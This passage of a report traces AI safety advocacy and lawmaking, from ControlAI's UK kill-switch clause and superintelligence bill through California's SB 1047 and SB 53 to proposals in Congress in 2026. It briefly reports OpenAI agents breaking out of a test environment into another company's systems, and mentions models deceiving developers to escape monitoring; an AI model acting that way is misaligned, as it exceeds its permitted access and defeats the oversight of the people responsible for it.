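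The first attempt to change the law came on 18 March 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, and a cross-party group of colleagues tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI had helped to draft the amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), which would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks, according to the UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). There also had to be a reasonable likelihood of severe harm, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption to infrastructure. The clause would also have required the minister to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.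 ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the clause could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, backed the clause. That is about a quarter as many as had signed ControlAI's statement by May, though some of the 11 may not have signed it. The gap suggests that backing a specific clause was a bigger step than signing the statement.

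On 3 June, Parliament's page for NC12 still showed that the Commons had not considered or decided on it. By 14 August the bill was in the Lords, as UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows. NC12 had presumably not been added to the bill, since Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, soon proposed a similar power there. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* quotes him calling it a "vital safety net". The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

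By then Sobel had moved on to a bill of his own, which would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can get around or disable the human authorities in charge. A regulator could hardly test for those effects before such a system existed, so the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help someone build one.

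Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. ControlAI published the letter. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

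This letter is better evidence of deep support for ControlAI in Parliament than the original statement, because it endorsed a particular bill and an outright ban, against the government's wishes. If everyone who signed the letter had also been among the statement's 93 Westminster signatories in May, about three-quarters of those 93 would have gone on to back the bill and the ban. The true share is probably lower, since some may have joined after the summer's accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, which gave parliamentarians a reason for concern independent of any briefing.

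The government said that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled its second reading, when members first debate a bill's principles, for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill, like most from ordinary members, was unlikely to go much further without government support. On 18 November, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would soon lead that debate. If it was the first on the subject, the Commons can't have debated Sobel's bill at length five days earlier.

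According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled its own amendment to the same cyber security bill on 19 October to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes what appears to be the same clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

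NC12 may have helped make that bill the obvious place for AI measures, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Powers to inspect are also much weaker than a power to shut systems down. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the cross-party Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British law on frontier AI.

At the start of December 2026, the UK still didn't have the regulation that ControlAI's statement calls for. The Labour government had promised a law on the most powerful AI models but had not introduced a frontier AI bill under Keir Starmer or his successor, Burnham. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government that couldn't agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

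Burnham had become much more alarmed. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda and to seek an international "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

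The September letter had asked him to use the G20 presidency in a similar way to this, though to seek a ban on superintelligence. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his concern to recent conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies.

ControlAI concentrated on backbench MPs and peers, and had little direct access to ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, by lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The technology department met Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind 37 times, more than all the non-industry groups combined. These figures exclude informal contacts, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

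### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has tried the same method in Canada, where its one employee had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months by May 2026. ControlAI's founder, Andrea (2026), credits these meetings with leading to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Andrea testified at the hearings, as did several other advocates of strict limits on AI, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

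In the United States, advocates working the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time jobs briefed 18 members of Congress, and staffers in more than 90 offices, over a similar period. In Britain, nine in ten introductory briefings were with the parliamentarians themselves. Members of Congress have much larger staffs than MPs, and advocates usually have to go through staffers first, so most of the American briefings depended on a staffer passing the message on.

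ControlAI also asks for more in Washington than its British statement did. It says it wants a global prohibition on superintelligence and doesn't support measures that leave the extinction risk in place, such as a moratorium on data centres. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that the group had spent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. The draft would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue.

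The group also advised on the companion bills to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report. These bills go further than ControlAI's draft. The House version would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard. Mynet didn't expect the Republican Congress of the time to pass the proposal from Sanders, an independent, and Casar, a Democrat.

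## How does an advocate's draft become state law?

American states have gone further than Congress or Parliament in turning AI safety proposals into law. California has the fullest record, because its legislature recognises the outside groups behind a bill and usually names them in public documents. One state senator there introduced two AI safety bills that had largely the same backers. The governor vetoed the first in 2024 and signed the second in 2025.

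### Outside sponsors in California

The legislature's lawyers define a sponsor as whoever "developed a piece of legislation and advocates its passage", according to the California Globe, a Sacramento news site. An outside group may bring finished text or only an idea. Legislators also ask groups for ideas, so the label "sponsor" doesn't show who approached whom.

The group needs a legislator willing to be the bill's author, and usually wants one who cares about the subject and has some standing with the relevant committees. Once it finds one, it gives up formal control, because the author decides which amendments to accept and can drop the bill.

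The author's staff then work on the wording with the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers vet every bill. The staff also prepare a fact sheet, fill in the committee's background papers and look for supporters. According to the California Globe, they always revise these materials, even when the sponsor writes the first version. KQED's *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups* found that the legislature's lawyers also draft bills unofficially for powerful interest groups, at public expense. These lawyers may therefore have already written some of the text that a group brings to a legislator.

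Before a committee hears the bill, its staff write an analysis that explains what the bill would change and typically lists the organisations for and against it. The sponsor helps the author with talking points and testimony. The bill needs a majority of the committee to move on. Opponents send letters asking for changes, and the author bargains with them, sometimes for several months. The full chamber then votes, the other chamber goes through the same steps, and if it changes the text, the first chamber votes again. The sponsor then has to persuade the governor to sign the bill.

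Critics of the system think legislators carry bills they don't understand. Assemblyman Ken Cooley told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that he hadn't written the complicated climate bill he was carrying and was "certainly not an energy expert". Defenders usually reply that so many people revise a sponsored bill that the sponsor can't dictate it. The sponsor can't dictate the wording, but the people most likely to spot a flaw in a technical clause are the bill's opponents.

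No law requires a bill's author to name its sponsor. Mary Kroeger, a political scientist who has studied these bills, argues in her *Supporting Information* that legislators nearly always do so anyway. Her best example is an FBI sting in the late 1980s, in which undercover agents posing as companies got two bills introduced and the official analyses listed the fake companies as sponsors. But legislative staff and lobbyists privately told KQED reporters in Sacramento that authors often refuse to identify the groups involved. A named sponsor is therefore good evidence that a group was involved in a bill, but groups may also have been involved in bills that list no sponsor.

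### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed three outside sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action. The bill had backing from people worried about corporate power as well as people worried about catastrophe. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, presented it as a way to hold "Big Tech" accountable for its "unchecked power" in a release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

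The March 2024 text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or likely to perform as well as one that was. Before training such a model, developers had to decide whether they could rule out certain hazardous capabilities, including helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties and causing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers that could rule them out had to certify this under penalty of perjury.

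A developer that couldn't rule them out would have to protect the model from theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety protocol. It would then have to test the trained model and hold back its release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the certificates and issue guidance. Companies that rent out computing power would have to check customers buying enough to train a covered model. The state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

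The bill's text changed as it moved through the legislature, partly to fix a drafting error. The committee's staff noticed that a phrase meant for deletion was still in the definition of a covered model, and Wiener agreed to remove it. By the time the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill, it included audits by independent firms from 2028.

The largest changes came on 15 August 2024. Wiener removed the perjury penalty and replaced the Frontier Model Division with a smaller Board of Frontier Models. Researchers who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's open model would no longer count as its developer. He also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Under the earlier standard, a developer would have had to be confident that its model wouldn't cause critical harm. Reasonable care is the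 ordinary test in American negligence law and concerns conduct, so a careful developer could meet it even if something went wrong.

The TechRepublic headline *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credits the AI company. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, published the sponsors' explanation, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which presented the changes as the product of talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. That account is compatible with the view of others, reported by the Los Angeles Times (2024), that the changes weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass the Assembly.

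The concessions won over some of the industry. Anthropic and Elon Musk gave cautious support, while Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), an industry coalition argued that AI rules should be national and that the bill would undermine innovation. The coalition quoted Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed". Democratic governors value support from their state's party leaders, so Pelosi's opposition probably hurt the bill more than another company's would have.

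The AI researcher Andrew Ng told KQED that start-ups would have to hire lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". The final bill partly addressed this concern by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few start-ups could afford. But it couldn't satisfy people who thought the risk was imaginary, because they would see any cost of guarding against it as waste. Calvin replied that people could support the bill without believing that an AI would wake up and kill everyone. He argued for the bill in the press under his own organisation's name, which advocates who take the insider approach usually avoid. In California, sponsors are public enough that they can't easily leave all the talking to the bill's author. Both sides also published polls.

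The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then approved the amended text by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Olle publicly urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need to act alone if Congress didn't. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would hold large systems to strict standards even for the most basic tasks, regardless of where they were used. He wanted rules to be based on an analysis of how AI systems'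 abilities were developing.

The blogger thezvi replied to Newsom line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He thought Newsom had made the bill sound more burdensome than it was, since it mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That fairly describes the core of the final text, but it leaves out the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047's scope is hard to take at face value, because a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and puts its heaviest duties on an even smaller group of companies. If his real worry had been dangerous small models, SB 53 would have been the worse bill. A veto message gives the reasons a governor is willing to defend in public. An advocate who had extended SB 1047 to smaller models to satisfy the message might well have received a second veto.

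After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group's task was to help California "develop workable guardrails", with an emphasis on evidence. The group published its final report in June 2025.

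The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained how the report related to Wiener's new bill. The working group recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. It wanted companies to disclose how they assess and reduce the risks of their models, and compared nondisclosure to the tobacco industry's concealment of its own cancer research. It suggested requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It also recommended considering protection for whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that breaks a company's own policy but no existing law, and stressed independent evaluation of safety measures.

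The report's advice on whom to regulate was less convenient for Wiener. It advised lawmakers to make thresholds easy to change and warned against singling out developers by general features such as size, because small companies can build influential and risky models. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

The report helped advocates mainly because the governor had commissioned it. SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside audits, but Wiener could now present disclosure and incident reporting as the advice of the governor's own experts. Segerie's officials in Paris had welcomed the same kind of reassurance. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, described the bill in its letter to the committee as an application of the working group's principle of "trust but verify".

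Opponents of SB 53 cited the report too. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, another technology trade group, used its warning about developer size to argue against the bill's revenue threshold. They also cited its advice to be careful about publishing specific weaknesses in AI models.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

SB 53's outside sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047. The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, before the working group's final report appeared, so that vote doesn't measure support for the finished bill. The Assembly's privacy committee then approved a version by 10 to 0.

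That version was considerably stronger than the one that became law. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a bill that protected contractors as well as employees, let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered, and required independent audits from 2030. Amendments of 5 September 2025 removed the contractor protections, the attorney general's power and the audit requirement, which the committee said was meant to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

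| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Same computing threshold, but the main duties fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with set contents such as a shutdown capability | Company writes, publishes and follows its own plan, with no set standard |
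| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Independent audits | Required | None |
| Oversight | New board that could issue regulations | No new regulator; the state's emergency office receives reports |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
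| Cloud companies | Must check large customers | No duties |
| Whistleblowers | Employees can report violations | Protects employees who work on serious risks |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned, if the legislature funds it |

The size of the change is clearest in the penalties. Under SB 1047, a penalty of 10% of the training cost would have been about $10 million for the cheapest model covered. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

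People who see SB 53 as a gain can point out that a frontier company used to be free to publish a safety policy and then ignore it. A large developer in California must now have a policy, follow it and avoid materially false statements about it. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally, which matters because the most serious dangers may appear before release. Anthropic argued in its letter that without such a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back safety work to compete.

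Anthropic's letter also helps the other side of the argument, because it said that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did most of what the bill required. If so, the law changes little until a company wants to do less, and even then it gives only limited protection. The law doesn't require a company's plan to be good in the first place, and the company can weaken the plan as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

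The incident rules became much less useful as an early warning. Under SB 53 a developer has to report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, only if it results in death or injury, so the state may not hear about either until people have been hurt. Even if nobody has been hurt, though, a developer has to report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The September amendments removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers, who might be the first to see such behaviour.

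SB 1047's stronger provisions never became law, so SB 53 is a clear gain over what California had before. It is less clear whether Wiener and the sponsors needed to give up the audits. Newsom had not objected to audits in his veto message, and his working group favoured independent evaluation. The privacy committee had approved, with no votes against, a bill that contained them. Industry groups were still asking for changes after the September cuts, although the committee noted that some might not have had time to update their positions. But a governor doesn't have to put all his objections in writing, and the people who negotiated the final text may have known what he would refuse. The audits would not have started until 2030, so the legislature has several years to put them back.

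### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats. Bores, like Wiener, later ran for Congress. The bill that reached Governor Kathy Hochul had much in common with SB 53, including a published safety plan and incident reporting, but it was stricter. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the whistleblower rules covered contractors. The New York bill lacked some of SB 53's provisions, such as a report on each released model and a procedure for updating the definitions.

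Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was also the central provision of SB 1047, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law kept the 72-hour deadline and created a dedicated office within the state's financial regulator to oversee frontier developers, an idea California had dropped.

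In both states, the legislature was willing to pass a stronger bill than the governor would sign. An outside sponsor can help a bill's author find dozens of votes and still have to accept the governor's terms. AI companies also know this, and can save their main effort for the governor.

The terms seem to vary from one governor to another. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires independent audits of frontier AI companies, a requirement that California had removed from SB 53 the year before. The companies are largely the same in every state, so an audit done for Illinois may provide most of the benefit of a Californian one. A provision that fails in one legislature can succeed in another while the draft is still current, unless Congress preempts state rules on audits, as the original FRONTIER Act would.

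The evidence of what advocates did differs by state. In California, official documents name the outside sponsors of both bills, and other documents show them explaining amendments and lobbying the governor. Given how the legislature defines a sponsor, we can safely conclude that they helped develop the bills. The documents don't show which clauses they wrote, whether they or Wiener made the first approach, or which of the September cuts they accepted willingly. Anthropic's contribution is the easiest to trace to particular wording, because the press covered the company's requests for changes to SB 1047.

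New York has no equivalent of California's listing, and the word "sponsor" there means a legislator. There is no public account of how the Secure AI Project and the RAISE Act's authors divided the work. For Illinois, the main evidence is Encode's own statement that it helped to pass the law. Its staff attended the signing, which shows that someone in the governor's or the authors' offices valued them. That gives the claim some support, but it doesn't show that they drafted anything.

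### Do outside groups' bills pass more often?

Three states and four bills are too few to show whether an outside draft makes a law more likely. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, studied the question on a much larger scale, using the sponsors named in California's bill analyses. Between 1993 and 2014, about 40% of the bills introduced and more than 60% of the bills that became law had an outside sponsor. Those shares imply that sponsored bills became law at a little over twice the rate of the others.

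Journalists have found a similar pattern. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* reports that 67% of sponsored bills became law in the 2013–14 session, compared with 43% of all bills. The 43% includes sponsored bills, so the gap between sponsored and unsponsored bills was wider than these figures show. All but four legislators carried at least one sponsored bill. Counts of sponsored bills vary. Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation* reports that 27% of bills were sponsored in 2011–12, but warns that the true share is higher because staff sometimes fail to flag a sponsor and authors sometimes rewrite a bill completely at the end of a session.

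Sponsored bills may differ from other bills in ways that affect their chances, so Kroeger matched each sponsored bill with an unsponsored one similar in features such as length, urgency, number of cosponsors and whether the author belonged to the majority party. Sponsored bills were still about 40 percentage points more likely to become law.

But that figure is too high for groups like Encode. Many outside sponsors are state agencies and local governments, whose bills do especially well. When Kroeger looked only at bills with at least one sponsor that wasn't a public body, the advantage fell to between 17 and 24 points, depending on the method. She infers from the public bodies' success that campaign money doesn't explain the pattern, since their lobbyists aren't allowed to contribute to candidates. Their success may also reflect the kind of bill they bring, since an agency that wants to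 correct an outdated section of its own statute will seldom meet much resistance.

Hidden sponsors are another difficulty. A group that expects a bill to fail might ask the bill's author not to name it as a sponsor, so that the failure counts as unsponsored and the group's record looks better than it is. Kroeger tested how much concealment it would take to overturn her result by reclassifying a random share of the failed, unsponsored bills as sponsored. Sponsored Assembly bills from 2009 to 2014 started with a 44-point advantage. Reclassifying 15% of the failed, unsponsored bills cut the advantage to 28 points, and it disappeared only when she reclassified half. That much concealment seems unlikely, but KQED's interviews make a moderate amount quite plausible, which would also shrink the smaller advantage of the private groups.

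Even a correct figure wouldn't show that the draft caused the bill to pass, because sponsored and unsponsored bills would pass at different rates even if outside drafts made no difference. Groups have limited staff and reputations to protect, so they tend to sponsor bills they think can pass and take them to authors who are good at getting bills passed. Kroeger's matching can't account for a lobbyist's private judgement that a bill has the votes. Unsponsored bills also include some that their authors introduced to make a point and never expected to pass.

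Besides supplying text, a sponsor finds witnesses, gathers supporters and keeps pushing when the author's staff are busy with something else. Kroeger could control for one part of this work, the letters of support and opposition that groups send to committees. In the 2011–12 session, recorded opposition cut a bill's odds of passing by about two-thirds, but sponsored bills kept a large advantage after she accounted for the letters. She concludes that sponsorship contributes something beyond ordinary support. Hall and Deardorff's theory would suggest that this contribution is mostly labour. If so, an organisation that mails a model bill to fifty legislatures and does nothing else shouldn't expect results like those of a Californian sponsor.

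Isolating the draft's effect would require an experiment that gave every bill author the same lobbying support and gave a random half finished text as well. Nobody appears to have run one, and an advocacy group with one important bill would probably not agree to withhold its draft.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, studied which state legislators use model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that gives conservative legislators drafts favouring business. He found that legislators relied on these bills most when they already sympathised with business and lacked the time and resources to write their own. Hall and Deardorff would predict something close to this, that drafts go to allies who are short of staff. Kroeger similarly found that Californian legislators used fewer sponsored bills as they gained experience.

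By that reasoning, AI safety groups should have found it easiest to place their drafts in states with small, part-time legislatures. Yet California, New York and Illinois all have full-time legislatures with relatively large staffs. The groups may have chosen states for their size and importance to AI companies, not for how badly their legislatures needed help. Unlike business, AI safety may also lack existing sympathisers in some states.

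*Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity, used software to compare the wording of nearly a million bills from across the country with known model legislation. It found that over eight years legislators had copied more than 10,000 bills almost entirely from these models, and that more than 2,100 of those bills became law.

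This is far below KQED's 67%, but the two figures measure different things. KQED counted bills in one state capital that had a sponsor who had come forward and was usually working to pass them. The national investigation counted bills with copied text, regardless of who promoted them or how hard, in states that pass bills at very different rates. It also had no matched set of uncopied bills, so it can show that copying is common but not whether copied bills do better or worse than others. Its method would also miss much of what AI safety groups do. Software can detect that New York's final law shares language with SB 53, but not whether an advocate, a company or the governor's lawyers put it there.

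None of these studies deals much with AI. Of the roughly 8,500 Assembly bills from 2009 to 2014 that Kroeger sorted by subject, only 69 concerned technology, and probably few of those faced opponents as rich as Google and Meta. SB 1047 and SB 53 are a useful supplement because they had the same author and most of the same sponsors but different outcomes. SB 1047 had whatever advantage a sponsor's work brings, and the governor still vetoed it. The differences in 2025 were SB 53's weaker text and an official report that its supporters could draw on.

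Passage rates also don't measure how much of a bill's original content remains when it passes. In a dataset like Kroeger's, SB 53 would count as one full success for its outside sponsors, even though the audits were removed.

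## What has become of the drafts offered to Congress?

Advocates have offered Congress complete draft laws on frontier AI since 2024, and it has enacted none of them. The Center for AI Policy relied on this method more than anyone else in the early years. Four volunteers with no political experience launched the center in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. It never had more than ten full-time employees, and it closed in 2025.

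### The Center for AI Policy

The Center's main draft was a model law called the Responsible AI Act. The Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described it in a funding appeal shortly before the closure. The act would require developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems to hire private auditors. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate, so developers would in effect need a licence.

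The draft would also let people who had together lost at least $1 billion sue over a disaster that the auditors failed to prevent. A developer couldn't escape liability by shifting responsibility to a business partner with too little money to pay. The largest data centres would have to check who their customers were, and wholesalers would have to report selling 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter.

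The Center published this text in April 2024 and revised it a year later, when Republicans controlled Congress, to rely more on private auditors and less on officials. It also wrote narrower model bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning by frontier developers for offices unwilling to support a whole regulatory regime.

Legislators had produced little comparable to the Responsible AI Act. Green-Lowe says that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a one-page framework in 2023 and still had not turned it into a bill. Four other senators took eight months to turn a two-page framework into a bill that covered only weapons of mass destruction. But Green-Lowe presents the Responsible AI Act as a proof of concept that gave policymakers something to discuss, not as a bill that a member had agreed to sponsor.

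He counts 406 meetings between the Center and congressional offices in just under two years. He says its staff saw most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers about once a quarter. He presumably means a fairly small group who followed AI closely, since 406 meetings come to only about 50 a quarter and Congress has 535 voting members. Concentrating on them was sensible because the most interested offices can make the most use of an advocate's help.

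The Center's strongest claim to have changed legislation is Green-Lowe's report that three senior members' offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. The edits gave a safety office more power, protected the financial independence of safety officials, and assigned new powers to an agency able to use them. He doesn't name the offices because that would break Washington convention, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of the three bills passed, which he blames on an unusually unproductive Congress.

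Its endorsements are easier to verify. The Center publicly backed about a dozen bills, and three of the offices behind them quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act. That bill would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, so that terrorists couldn't order the ingredients of a weapon designed with AI. Green-Lowe argues that when nobody endorses such a bill, members conclude that experts don't think the risk is important. Endorsing a bill takes an advocacy group very little effort, so the lack of other endorsements suggests that few groups were following Congress closely enough to offer one.

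Several offices also invited the Center to propose AI measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. It ran out of money while still pursuing them.

One former employee later wrote that nobody really knows whether the Center had any impact. The employee blamed the closure partly on the Center's own mistakes, saying it hired too quickly, put people in the wrong roles and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. People familiar with the funding told the employee that these failings had mattered more than any general reluctance to pay for advocacy.

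Funders were also wary of advocacy, which can turn an issue partisan or help pass a bad law that is hard to replace. The former employee thinks they set the bar for funding it too high and that their habits favour research, which produces visible results sooner. Green-Lowe estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. The former employee put the ratio nearer five to one and estimated that advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding.

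Funders of this work could reasonably reply that a lopsided ratio isn't necessarily wrong. The best argument for more advocates is that most governance research stops several steps short of a bill, while staffers keep asking for bill text. But the Center had text and meetings in which to offer it, and still found no way to get it enacted, so more drafts alone would probably not have helped.

The Center also closed at an unlucky time. Green-Lowe had argued that the staffers who already asked it for advice would do so again after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to alarm Congress. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the Center had been closed for about a year.

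### The proposals of 2026

The five main proposals offered to Congress in 2026 differ most in who could stop a dangerous model and in what would happen to state laws.

| Proposal | Who offered it | Main requirements | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members | Reporting, outside audits and whistleblower protection, plus provisions on jobs, education and research | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
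| FRONTIER Act | The same six members | Safety plans, audits, outside verifiers and emergency orders | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Introduced, with no known committee approval |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Ability to shut systems down, incident reports and emergency orders | No override of state AI laws | Introduced, with no known committee approval |
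| Senate proposal | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Reasonable precautions against catastrophe, and a power to block models | Stops states enforcing laws on some catastrophic risks | Talks, with no known introduction |
| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Testing, disclosure, outside evaluation and court orders | Overrides some laws, including California's | No known sponsor in Congress |

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began with a discussion draft, text that members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. They released the 269-page document on 4 June with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry,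 labour and civil society groups. The House Democrats' commission on AI also found it inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

Seven weeks later, the six members introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors, credits researchers, experts and "civil society advocates" with improving the text. The release names none of them and lists no outside endorsers. Advocates therefore very likely influenced the bill, but the public record doesn't show which clauses they changed.

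The bill's duties increase with a company's size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about serious incidents. A company with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it and be audited every year.

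The bill adds a licensed "independent verification organisation" for companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion. An auditor would check whether the company followed its plan, while the verifier would judge whether the plan and safeguards were good enough. California's SB 53 has no such check. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this because verifiers can raise their expectations as the technology changes, without waiting for Congress to rewrite technical standards.

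The verifiers' test is loose, however, because a company's safeguards pass if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who expects AI to cure most diseases could therefore accept a large risk. Officials could also exempt more companies by raising the bill's size thresholds, but the summary gives them no power to lower the thresholds if a smaller developer became dangerous.

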